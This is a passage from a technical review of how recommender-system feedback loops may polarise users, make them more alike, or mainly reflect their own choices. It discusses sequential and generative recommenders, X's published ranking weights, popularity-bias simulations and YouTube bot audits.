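Other models with built-in drift add support for the argument but have similar limits. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports that initially neutral populations polarised more than already divided ones, which fits the idea that small differences have the most room to grow. But its recommender filters by content and virality rather than using collaborative filtering. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) also lets creators adapt to their audiences, and proves that a population split between two opposite poles can never leave that state. But its definition of such a split includes populations where everyone is at the same pole,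 so the theorem also covers complete agreement.

Most of these models also leave out effects that counteract reinforcement, such as boredom. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom creates the opposite feedback loop, in which seeing more of something makes it less appealing. The linear version of the model by Jiang and colleagues can represent this. If interest after each exposure is $(1+k)$ times its previous value plus a constant, it diverges when $k$ is positive but settles at a fixed level when $k$ is between −2 and 0. With $k = -0.2$, each exposure closes a fifth of the distance to that level.

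People may also deliberately ignore some recommendations to limit how far their preferences move. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who do this, whereas users in earlier opinion models absorb everything the system recommends. Whether drift enlarges a difference between two groups then depends partly on which group is more inclined to ignore recommendations.

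## How sequential recommenders react to small differences in behaviour

The models described so far add up a user's clicks without regard to their order. Sequential recommenders use that order, so a single recent video can change what comes next. Small differences can therefore affect the feed within minutes, although the effect can fade as quickly.

### From a history to the next item

GRU4Rec, an early neural model of this kind, comes from *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). It keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers summarising the session so far. After each click, it computes a candidate state $\hat h_t$ from the new item and the old state, and blends the two:

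$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat h_t$$

The model learns how to set $z_t$, which lies between 0 and 1. It then uses the new state to compute a probability for every possible next item. If $z_t$ were always 0.2, the old state would keep 80% of its weight after one click and about 11% after ten. GRU4Rec resets the state when a session ends, as *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (2018) describes.

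Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, replaced this running summary with attention, a method that looks back over the whole list and gives each past action a weight. Their model, SASRec, keeps the latest $n$ actions and drops anything older. It represents each action by the embedding of the item plus a second embedding for its position in the list. From these it computes a query $q$ for the latest action, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every action $j$. The weight on action $j$ is

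$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^{\top}k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q^{\top}k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the embeddings. The weighted sum of the values passes through a small neural network, and the model may repeat the whole step several times. The result is a vector $F$, and the score of a candidate item is the product of $F$ and that item's embedding.

SASRec uses the same kind of product as matrix factorisation, but it computes the user's vector afresh from recent actions instead of storing it. Kang and McAuley found that adding a stored user embedding did not improve accuracy. The model's attention fell mostly on recent actions when the data was sparse and extended to older ones when it was dense.

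Large platforms have since moved towards generative recommenders, which treat a user's history much as a language model treats text. *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (2026) defines the history as a sequence of pairs, each an item and an action such as "click", "buy" or "dislike", from which the model predicts the next interaction. Some of these models generate recommendations instead of scoring items one by one. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains that TIGER, for example, gives each item a short series of codes and generates the next item's codes in order. OneRec generates recommendations for a whole session, merging the usual stages of finding and ranking candidates.

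These systems already operate at large scale. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes software that has run generative models for more than nine months in applications with an average of 400 million daily users. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a production model with a billion parameters in its core, trained on trillions of recorded behaviours.

### Two users and four extra seconds

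Tom and Nadia have watched the same ten videos in the same order. The fourth, seventh, eighth and ninth were about sport and the rest were about cooking. Tom watched every video for 10 seconds. Nadia did too, except for the eighth, a boxing clip, which she watched for 14 seconds.

Plain SASRec would give Tom and Nadia identical feeds, because its input contains only items and positions. Suppose instead that a simplified model weights each video by the seconds watched, multiplied by 0.8 for every video watched since. Sport then makes up 49.6% of Tom's weighted history and 52.3% of Nadia's. The system shows each user a video from the topic with the most weight, and both users watch each video for 10 seconds.

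| Videos since the tenth | Sport in Tom's history | Tom's next video | Sport in Nadia's history | Nadia's next video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% | cooking | 52.3% | sport |
| 1 | 38.8% | cooking | 62.3% | sport |
| 2 | 30.4% | cooking | 70.1% | sport |
| 3 | 24.0% | cooking | 76.3% | sport |
| 5 | 15.0% | cooking | 85.0% | sport |

The feeds have nothing in common from the first recommendation onwards, and the histories go from 2.7 to 70 points apart in five videos. Only the model's input changes, while its trained weights stay fixed. This is the fast loop, in which an action changes the input, the input changes the next recommendation, and the user's response becomes the next input.

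Nadia's four extra seconds raise sport's share by less than three percentage points, so they change the ranking only if sport was already just short of half. If sport had started at 40%, both users would have seen cooking, and the effect of the extra seconds would have shrunk by a fifth with each further video. A rule that always picks the leading topic erases most small differences and greatly amplifies a few.

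The result also changes if the system draws the next topic at random, in proportion to the shares. As with the Pólya urns, the average gap between many users like Nadia and many like Tom would then stay at 2.7 points. But here every video moves a user's share about a fifth of the way towards the topic drawn, and the share settles only when the history is all sport or all cooking. Tom ends up with only sport 49.6% of the time and Nadia 52.3%. They finish with different topics in half of all cases, and two users with identical histories would do so just as often. Two accounts that end up with different topics are therefore poor evidence that a particular difference between them was the cause, and showing that it was would take many accounts of each kind.

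### Leaving a pattern

Short memory also makes it easier for a user to change what the system recommends. Suppose Nadia has watched another 100 sport videos and now wants cooking back. Watching four cooking videos for 10 seconds each is enough to put cooking ahead again. If the system added up all her viewing time without discounting older videos, she would need to watch 99. Four sport videos sent by a friend would also be enough to turn a long-standing cooking feed into a sport feed.

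However, she has to find those four videos herself, through search or a link, because her feed no longer contains any. Skipping the sport videos doesn't help in this model, because her old sport and cooking seconds fade at the same rate and sport stays ahead. Recency helps a user escape only if different behaviour enters the history, or if the system counts a skip as evidence against a topic. Occasional random recommendations would also give her something else to respond to.

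### Retraining on everyone's sequences

The example assumed that the model connects a boxing clip with other sport videos. It learns such connections from the sequences of all its users, and retraining on new sequences is the slow loop. Suppose 100 earlier users lingered on the boxing clip, and 30 of them then watched a gym workout and 25 a football match. Nadia, who has never watched a gym video, gets the workout. So do the next 100 users who linger on the clip, and 60 of them watch it. At the next retraining, the data contain 90 cases of boxing followed by the gym and still 25 of boxing followed by football. The gym's lead has grown from 5 cases to 65 because the later users were not shown football after the clip, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

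The slow loop therefore makes the fast loop collaborative. How long Nadia watches the clip determines which earlier users she resembles, and what those users watched next determines what she sees. The feeds of people who linger on the clip become more like one another and less like the feeds of people who scroll past it.

In the two-group model, mixing the groups' data shrank a small gap because the system could barely tell the groups apart. A sequential model can train on everyone's data together and still preserve the gap, provided the difference in behaviour has predicted other people's interests. If lingering on boxing predicts an interest in gym videos across the whole population, the shared weights encode that pattern, and the same model recommends different videos to Tom and Nadia. If the extra seconds predict nothing, perhaps because people often put their phones down mid-video, the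 model should learn to ignore them.

### How fast platforms update

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is the most detailed public account of a fast retraining system. It describes a recommender that keeps training on live user actions after launch. The recommender sends updated user and item embeddings to the servers about once a minute, and the remaining weights, which change more slowly, once a day. The paper names ByteDance's BytePlus Recommend as a user of Monolith, but does not name TikTok.

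Faster updates were meant to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues simulated different update intervals on a public advertising dataset and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without continuous training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. The gain from faster updates was tiny, but in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. None of these tests measured how faster updates affect the variety of a feed or differences between users. The accuracy gains do explain why a company would shorten the slow loop from days to minutes, which lets the model update during a single session.

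Monolith also forgets. It deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set period, which engineers can adjust for different kinds of data.

Other production systems react more slowly than the example with Tom and Nadia assumes. Many rely on stored scores or candidate lists, according to *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, so the user's latest action may not affect the next item. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system that processes long histories separately, in advance, because it has only a few hundred milliseconds to score an advertisement.

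### How X counts viewing time

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. In the description released in May, X (2026) says it has removed every hand-designed feature and relies on a transformer, a network built on attention, to learn relevance from each user's engagement history. For each candidate post, the model predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, report it and so on. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these predictions.

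The recommender uses viewing time in two ways. According to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026), the model's input history includes viewing time, so extra seconds on one post can change the predictions for others. The model also predicts how long the user will spend on each candidate, and that prediction has its own weight in the weighted sum.

X released its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, reports that this version gave the predicted probability of a like a weight of 0.5 and each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. A separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would linger had a weight of zero. Four more predicted seconds therefore added 0.016 to a post's score, as much as a rise of 3.2 percentage points in the chance of a like.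 That could decide a close ranking but little else. The weights also change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* put the weight of a like at 0.708 by early December. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72, so X does have a way to count evidence against a topic.

Several other parts of the code slow or weaken the fast loop. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a store of up to 750 scored posts that lasts three minutes, during which a refresh can reuse the old scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, and a later step penalises posts that are too similar to others in the feed. Rules like these would make Nadia's uninterrupted run of sport less likely.

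X's code also combines short-term and long-term memory. The released settings, as quoted in skills.cat's *x algo ml*, include a history of 128 actions, although the working system may use a different number. Older actions drop out of that history, but the system also keeps a learned embedding for each user. Someone who changes their habits could therefore replace their entire recent history while their older habits still influence which posts the system considers.

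Published weights don't show how much a few seconds on a given topic change a real feed, because that depends on the trained model. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considered the new code less transparent than it first appears. Tests with automated accounts, such as those run on TikTok and YouTube Shorts, measure this effect directly.

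### Sequential models retrained on their own output

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated both loops together in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* They used Amazon shopping histories from about 4,900 users for office products and 19,400 for toys and games. A language model played each user, using a profile based on that person's real purchases. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered every user five items, the simulated user chose one, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged data.

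The study compared SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score items directly, with TIGER and a version of OneRec, which generate item codes. The overlap figures below are the average Jaccard overlap between two users' lists in the last cycle. For example, two lists of five with two items in common would score 0.25. The Gini coefficient is calculated from all users' recommendations combined.

| Model | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first to last cycle |
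|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Every model's recommendations became more concentrated on popular items. The range of product categories in each user's list also shrank in nearly every comparison, fastest with SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The exception was OneRec on toys, where variety at the finest category level stayed about 50% above its starting point.

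Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing and to making users alike. The office data fit that conclusion well, but the toy data less so. On the toy data, OneRec's overlap peaked at 0.103 in the fourth cycle and was the highest of the four models at the end. Both generative models were also highly concentrated from the start.

The generative models' recommendations also narrowed in a less visible way. An item's first code selects a broad region of the catalogue, and later codes pick out items within it. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. Variety in the final code fell much less, so TIGER still recommended different items, but from fewer regions. A larger model kept more regions in use. On toys, OneRec with 3 billion parameters still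 used 129 first codes at the end, compared with 63 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

Yang and colleagues also compared codes built from product descriptions with codes built from shoppers' behaviour. For TIGER on office products, the behavioural codes lost more variety, possibly because they already place popular items close together before the feedback loop begins. For OneRec on toys, the description-based codes lost more variety at the finer levels.

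These results come from a single run of each configuration, and Yang and colleagues did not calibrate the simulated shoppers against real ones. The shoppers also had to pick one of the five items they were shown, so all new training data came from the feed. This corresponds to the extreme case in the earlier model of constant tastes, the one in which the feed determines all clicks. *EchoTrace* (2026) uses a less extreme design for recommenders built on language models. It adds only a set fraction of the recommended items to the training data and takes the rest of the data from users' real activity.

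The simulation by Yang and colleagues also did not track a gap between groups, so its overlap figures don't rule out divergence between, say, buyers of board games and buyers of dolls. Its simulated shoppers chose items without spending any time on them, so it could not test the effect of spending a few extra seconds on an item.

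## The case that the loop makes users more alike

A video that many people have watched appears more often in the data than an obscure one. A recommender trained on that data suggests the video to more people, and some of them watch it, which adds more views to the data for the next retraining. On this view, the loop draws everyone towards the same few items, whatever they liked at the start. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines the underlying problem, popularity bias, as recommenders' tendency to show already well-known items disproportionately often.

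In the two-group model, a leaning that both groups shared could grow larger than the difference between them. Popularity is such a leaning, across a whole catalogue.

### How popular items pull ahead

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, describe one turn of the cycle with simple arithmetic. Let $\bar P$ be the average popularity of the items in the log, and suppose that recommended items exceed it by $\theta$. If the log holds $N$ interactions and users accept $K$ recommendations, the new average is

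$$\bar P + \frac{K\theta}{N+K}$$

For example, if the average item in a log of a million interactions has 500 viewers, the average recommended item has 800, and users add 100,000 interactions with recommended items, the log's average rises to about 527. The next recommendations start from this higher base. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that recommended items must become more popular every round, but this holds only if $\theta$ doesn't shrink faster than the base rises. It could shrink, because users who have already seen the most popular items have only less popular ones left.

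Common training methods tend to make $\theta$ positive. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a way of training matrix factorisation, takes an item the user has consumed and one they haven't, and adjusts the embeddings so that the first scores higher. A popular item is the consumed item in this comparison for many users, so training raises its score for almost everyone. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that item embeddings in BPR models line up along a single direction, and that an item's position along it has a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity.

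People can also follow popularity without any personalised ranking. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Salganik and colleagues in which participants used songs' popularity to decide whether to download them, and the gaps in success between songs widened.

In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, users become more alike for a different reason. Each item's value to a user is partly personal and partly common to everyone, and the recommender is given the common part from the start. It shares the same information about that part with everyone, so their choices converge. Users' choices overlapped most with recommendations, less when a perfect recommender had each user's full value for every item, and least with no recommendations. Recommendations therefore made users more alike than their tastes alone would have made them. But the recommender in this model didn't have to learn anything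 from clicks, so not all homogenisation comes from a feedback loop.

### A simulated community

The claim that retraining itself makes users more alike goes back largely to Chaney and colleagues. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Each user had a good but imperfect estimate of how much they would benefit from each item. In each round, users multiplied this estimate by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ was the item's position in their list, and picked the item with the highest result that they had not picked before. An item in tenth place therefore had to look more than six times as good as the item in first place for a user to pick it instead.

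Four of the six recommenders use familiar methods. One shows the most popular items, one matches item labels to the user's interests, one relies on the behaviour of the user's social contacts, and one uses matrix factorisation. The other two, included for comparison, are a random recommender and an "ideal" one that ranks items by their true benefit to each user. In one version of the simulation, the system trains once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations. In the other, it starts training after ten rounds and retrains in each of the remaining 90.

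Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whose embedding was most similar and computed the Jaccard overlap of what the two had consumed. They then subtracted the overlap the pair would have had with ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat. After a single training, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for all four ordinary recommenders and kept rising, without a matching gain for users.

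Overlap between near neighbours would rise whether all users were converging or splitting into separate camps. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the "tyranny of the majority" and niche echo chambers may both result from a system that relies too heavily on its current picture of each user. Their test with randomly matched pairs is more informative about whether everyone is converging. Overlap again exceeded the ideal for all four recommenders, most for the popularity-based one and least for the one that matched labels.

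The losses were also uneven, and users who fared worse relative to the ideal generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. The overlap may not have caused the loss, since a model that represents someone badly could both give them poor recommendations and treat them too much like other people.

*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, reports similar results from a replication averaged over 400 runs. Repeated training again had a much stronger effect than single training. But Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, found that changing one line of code reversed part of the result. When they paired users by their true tastes instead of by the model's embeddings, matrix factorisation and label matching made users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

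This is probably because a model gives similar lists to users it represents as similar, so pairing users by embedding selects the pairs whose lists match best. An ideal recommender gives similar lists to people with similar tastes, so pairing by taste raises the benchmark overlap. Random pairing favours neither the model nor the ideal recommender, so the results based on it are the stronger part of Chaney and colleagues' case.

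### A minority drawn towards the majority

Mansoury and colleagues compared men and women, whereas the users in the previous simulation did not belong to labelled groups. They used a million film ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. Men made up 72% of the users and gave 75% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender produced lists, simulated users accepted some of the films, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged data. The three recommenders were user-to-user collaborative filtering, BPR and a list of the most popular films. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and a smaller share of the catalogue appeared in anyone's list.

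Mansoury and colleagues then measured how far the two groups' genre profiles differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_g M_g \log\frac{M_g}{F_g}$$

where $M_g$ and $F_g$ are the shares of genre $g$ in men's and women's histories. The divergence is zero if the profiles are identical. It fell steeply with every recommender. Women's histories moved towards the profile of the original population, and also moved further from their own starting point than men's did.

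The difference in group size can produce this imbalance on its own. Suppose action films made up 30% of men's ratings and 20% of women's. Because men supplied three quarters of the data, the overall share would be 27.5%. If everyone's feed matched that figure, the women's share would rise by 7.5 points and the men's would fall by only 2.5. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have brought men closer to the original population, and they moved slightly away from it. This suggests that both groups were moving toward the most popular films rather than the average mix.

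The simulated users accepted films based on their position in the list, regardless of genre. The simulated women therefore could not favor the films they had previously preferred, which made convergence easier. Mansoury and colleagues describe the result as a change in how the system represents people's tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

A feed that is the same for everyone can serve a minority badly. Suppose 900 listeners want only pop, 100 want only folk, and all of them receive 90% pop and 10% folk. Nine in ten recommendations suit the pop listeners, but only one in ten suits the folk listeners. Checking only whether the groups saw different content would miss this problem, because the exposure gap between them and the amplification factor are both zero.

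Anwar and colleagues simulated a gradual version of this with 1,000 users, whose tastes were points on a line, clustered in the middle. Users consume items in the middle most, so recommenders based on past consumption favour those items for everyone. The average genre consumed by users at the edges moved strongly towards the middle. Their range of genres widened somewhat, but the range narrowed for users in the middle, so the average variety of what each user consumed hardly changed.

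Some of this harm looks avoidable. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) reports that giving more weight in BPR training to data from very active users with niche tastes improved recommendations and reduced popularity bias. Serving a minority better therefore does not have to make recommendations worse for the majority.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

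Barlacchi and colleagues tested a wider set of recommenders in the two-year simulation described earlier. They used the records of 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists, and of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 1,448 items. The Amazon items appear to be types of product, such as coffee. On each simulated day, users made as many choices as they had on that day in reality.

The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. It took five values: 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. Barlacchi and colleagues repeated every combination five times, with each of eight recommenders:

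- item-based collaborative filtering (ItemKNN);
- BPR;
- a neural version of matrix factorisation (NeuMF);
- three models that treat the log as a network of users and items (NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL);
- two hybrids that also use information about users and items, such as age or product category (DeepFM and DCN-V2).

On Amazon, average Jaccard overlap more than doubled from zero to full adoption for SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of total purchases rose from 0.71 to 0.95, which means a few items took most of the sales. On Last.fm, the largest rise in overlap was about 15%, with DCN-V2, and item-based filtering lowered overlap slightly.

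Before the simulation began, Barlacchi and colleagues measured what share of the catalogue each model recommended to at least one user, and the results help to explain these differences.

| Model | Share of Amazon catalogue | Share of Last.fm catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 2% | 57% |
| DCN-V2 | 4% | 7% |
| BPR | 7% | 14% |
| NGCF | 39% | 16% |
| NeuMF | 41% | 15% |
| DeepFM | 56% | 12% |
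| ItemKNN | 61% | 26% |
| SGL | 71% | 19% |

On Amazon, the three models that most increased overlap between users were the three that recommended the smallest share of the catalogue. SpectralCF recommended only about 25 items, so users who relied on it were choosing from nearly the same short list. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 recommended the smallest share and increased overlap the most. Eight models are too few to prove the connection, but much of the homogenisation seems to come from models that recommended very little of the catalogue before the loop started.

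The results also depended on the data. In the simulation, Last.fm's most popular music gained almost no new listeners. Its extra plays came from people who already listened to it, and repeat plays don't affect Jaccard overlap.

An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), used only Amazon data and a partly different set of models. LightGCN, another network-based model, recommended only the 20 most popular items and raised overlap by up to 110%. NeuMF was the most accurate model and lowered overlap by up to 33%, so a model can be accurate without making users more alike.

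### The diversity paradox

Several studies have found that recommenders increase the variety of what each person consumes but reduce the variety across all users combined. Researchers call this the diversity paradox, although both effects can happen at once. For example, if four shoppers each buy two items that nobody else buys, the group buys eight different items. If a recommender instead leads all four to buy the same four bestsellers, each shopper buys four different items rather than two, but the group buys only four rather than eight.

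In their 2026 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared adoption rates at the end of the two years. On Last.fm, individual consumption was more evenly spread at higher adoption rates with every model. On Amazon this effect was weaker, and total purchases became more concentrated. But when they held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, individual variety fell with every model on both datasets. They conclude that the apparent gain in variety is an illusion, because adoption affects only the starting level of variety, which the loop then reduces.

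Recommendations can't be the main cause of the fall, because it was much the same at zero adoption. Comparing adoption rates isolates the recommender's effect better, and shows that consumption was more even when users relied more on recommendations.

Some of the decline may come from how the measure works. Someone who has bought five things once each has a Gini coefficient of zero, which rises to 0.36 if they buy one of those things four more times. Purchase histories tend to become more uneven as repeat purchases accumulate, with or without a recommender.

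The zero-adoption case also contains a popularity loop, because 40% of the items that simulated users consider when choosing independently come from the current bestsellers. This baseline already pushes users towards the same items, so comparing adoption rates may understate how much recommendations make people alike.

### Moving together and moving closer

Other researchers look for homogenisation in the user embeddings. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (Sahil Medepalli, August 2026) argues that earlier work of this kind mistook a shift shared by all users for users moving closer together.

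For example, take two users with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1), and suppose that popularity bias adds 10 to the first number of each. They are now at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity has jumped from −1 to 0.98, but the distance between them is still 2. To remove the shared movement, Medepalli subtracts the average embedding $\bar u$ from each user's embedding $u$ and studies the covariance of what remains:

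$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u (u-\bar u)(u-\bar u)^{\top}$$

Medepalli counts only a contraction of the covariance $C$ as homogenisation. But $C$ measures how spread out users are in the model, and a shift they all share can make their recommendations identical without reducing that spread. Suppose the catalogue has a hit at (1, 0) and two niche items at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Before the shift, the two users have different niche items as their top recommendations. Afterwards, the hit scores 10 for both users and no niche item scores above 1, so both see the hit first.

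Medepalli then derives when $C$ contracts under BPR training. Each update shrinks a user's embedding slightly, because of a penalty $\gamma$ on large values, and moves it towards a consumed item and away from an unconsumed one. The derivation keeps item embeddings fixed and assumes that all users draw their consumed items from the same popularity-weighted distribution. The average push is then the same for everyone and cancels out of $C$. What remains is the shrinkage, which pulls users together, and chance differences in the items drawn, which push them apart. These balance at

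$$C^{*} = \frac{\eta\,\bar\delta^{2}}{2\gamma}\,Q$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar\delta$ the average size of a correction, and $Q$ the covariance of the item differences that drive the updates. With one number per user, the spread contracts if it is currently above $C^{*}$ and expands if it is below. With longer embeddings, the condition for contraction is $\det C^{*} < \det C$, which compares the volumes of the two clouds of users. A stronger penalty makes $C^{*}$ smaller, so contraction becomes more likely.

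Medepalli tested the condition on MovieLens-25M, a set of 25 million film ratings, using 64-dimensional embeddings. With the penalty $\gamma$ set to 0.1, the formula predicted contraction, and the typical variance per dimension fell by about 78%. With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, it predicted expansion, and the spread grew. Only the weaker penalty is realistic, because the stronger one makes the recommendations much worse.

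In a further test, the full feedback loop ran for 50 rounds at the realistic setting, with item embeddings free to change. The logarithm of the volume fell by 1.75%. If the run started from the same spread as the earlier tests, that is a fall of about 13% in the typical variance. The spread grew under random recommendations, so the recommender caused the contraction. Although the embeddings moved slightly closer together, users' recommended lists became less alike. The similarity between lists fell from about 0.108 to between 0.07 and 0.08 within ten rounds, then levelled off.

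This is useful evidence against a strong version of the homogenisation view, but it comes from one dataset and a setup with little room for further concentration. The recommendations used only about 1% of the catalogue, and the least popular films had disappeared from them by the third round. The theory also covers only users whose histories resemble the overall popularity distribution. Among the 1,000 most active users, 95% meet Medepalli's threshold for this, compared with only 42% of 1,000 users chosen at random. The theory therefore leaves out many of the niche users who are most at risk from popularity bias.

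Assuming that everyone draws from the same distribution also removes the main force that would keep users apart. Under the same update rule, two users whose average pushes differ would settle $\bar\delta/\gamma$ times that difference apart, a distance that is large when the penalty is weak. In an artificial test with weak penalties, the formula erred in the other direction, predicting that the spread would grow when it shrank. Medepalli therefore recommends the formula for detecting strong collapse, not for ruling out milder forms.

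### When average overlap rises and groups separate

People who expect the loop to drive groups apart reply that the overlap results average over all pairs of users. This average combines pairs within a group with pairs from different groups, and overlap can rise for one kind of pair while it falls for the other.

Suppose 50 cooking fans and 50 sport fans each watch ten videos. At first, each person watches one hit that everyone watches and nine videos that nobody else watches. Sport makes up 40% of what the cooking fans watch and 60% of what the sport fans watch. Later, each group has five hits of its own, and each person watches those and five videos that nobody else watches. Sport now makes up 10% of what the cooking fans watch and 90% of what the sport fans watch.

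| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a group | 0.053 | 0.333 |
| Overlap across groups | 0.053 | 0 |
| Average overlap, all pairs | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Gap in sport share | 20 points | 80 points |

Average overlap has tripled, although the two groups no longer share any videos. When the groups are unequal in size, the average reflects the minority even less. With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, 81% of all pairs are within the majority and fewer than 1% are within the minority.

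Overlap can also miss convergence. In an example from *T-RECS*, two users follow different creators whose work gradually becomes more similar, but their overlap stays at zero because they still have no items in common. *T-RECS* therefore measures the distance between the average items that two users consume. In its simulation of creators who adapt to their audiences, this distance grew beyond the ideal level for every ordinary recommender. *T-RECS* interprets this as homogenisation, but by its own definition a larger distance means that users were consuming less similar items.

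The reply doesn't apply to Mansoury and colleagues' comparison of men and women, which measured the difference between the groups directly and found that it shrank. It does apply to the doubling of overlap on Amazon, which Barlacchi and colleagues report only as an average over all pairs. A model that recommends about 25 items leaves little room for groups to separate, but BPR and DCN-V2 used more of the catalogue. Both datasets in that simulation include users' age and gender, so the same runs could show whether overlap rose across groups or only within them.

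## The case that users' own choices explain the divergence

In the arguments for divergence and for homogenisation, the feedback loop is the main cause of what people see. A third view is that people's own choices are the main cause. People have different interests before they open an app, and they use searches, subscriptions and links to find what they want. A recommender that learns from this behaviour mostly gives them more of what they were already choosing. When its suggestions differ from their choices, the suggestions tend to bring unusual users closer to what other people choose, because collaborative filtering bases part of each feed on other people's behaviour.

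The earlier model of constant tastes allows for this outcome. Suppose that only a fifth of clicks follow the feed ($c = 0.2$), that ranking doesn't exaggerate leads ($\beta = 1$), and that a tenth of each group's feed comes from the other group's clicks ($w = 0.9$). If the groups' tastes differ by 4 points, the gap in clicks settles at 3.8 points and the gap in exposure at 3.0, so the feeds differ less than the users' tastes do. Most of the evidence on whether real platforms are close to these settings concerns political videos on YouTube.

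### Where the demand comes from

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) summarises two studies of real browsing logs. People often reached extreme videos from other websites, and such videos were uncommon in long sessions driven by recommendations. These findings fit the supply-and-demand hypothesis of the political scientists Munger and Phillips, which is that fringe videos do well because some people want them and platforms make it easy to reach a small audience and earn money from it.

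Data on other sensitive material also suggest that recommendations based on users' histories can moderate what users see. In the film data from *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, matrix factorisation recommended fewer items with content warnings than users' histories contained. The pattern was similar in a second dataset, where the personalised model consistently reduced the warnings and random recommendations amplified them most.

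However, people's preference for agreeable material is weaker than the demand view might suggest. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reviews research on selective exposure, the tendency to engage with information that fits one's existing views. The average effect is usually small, and people seek out agreeable information more than they avoid information that challenges their views. A small group may still have a strong preference that the average hides.

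### Bots that replay real viewing histories

A log of what someone watched can't show what they would have watched without recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that first replay a real person's viewing history and then follow a fixed rule.

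The histories came from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users and were recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave every video the partisan score of its channel. Scores had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and videos more than two standard deviations to the right of the average counted as far right. The researchers chose 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from mostly centrist viewers and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right videos. Histories of the far-right kind made up only about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained almost none.

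For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. One of them, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three stopped following the person:

- one always took the top video in the sidebar, which YouTube labels "up next";
- one picked at random from the top 30 sidebar videos;
- one picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

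The study measures user preference by subtracting a rule-following bot's partisan score from the control's average partisan score. A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied.

The difference was small for centrist viewers, with an effect size below 0.2 in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' preprint, and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the difference for the two sidebar rules and 0.002 for the homepage rule, so twenty would add 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Results were similar for far-left histories.

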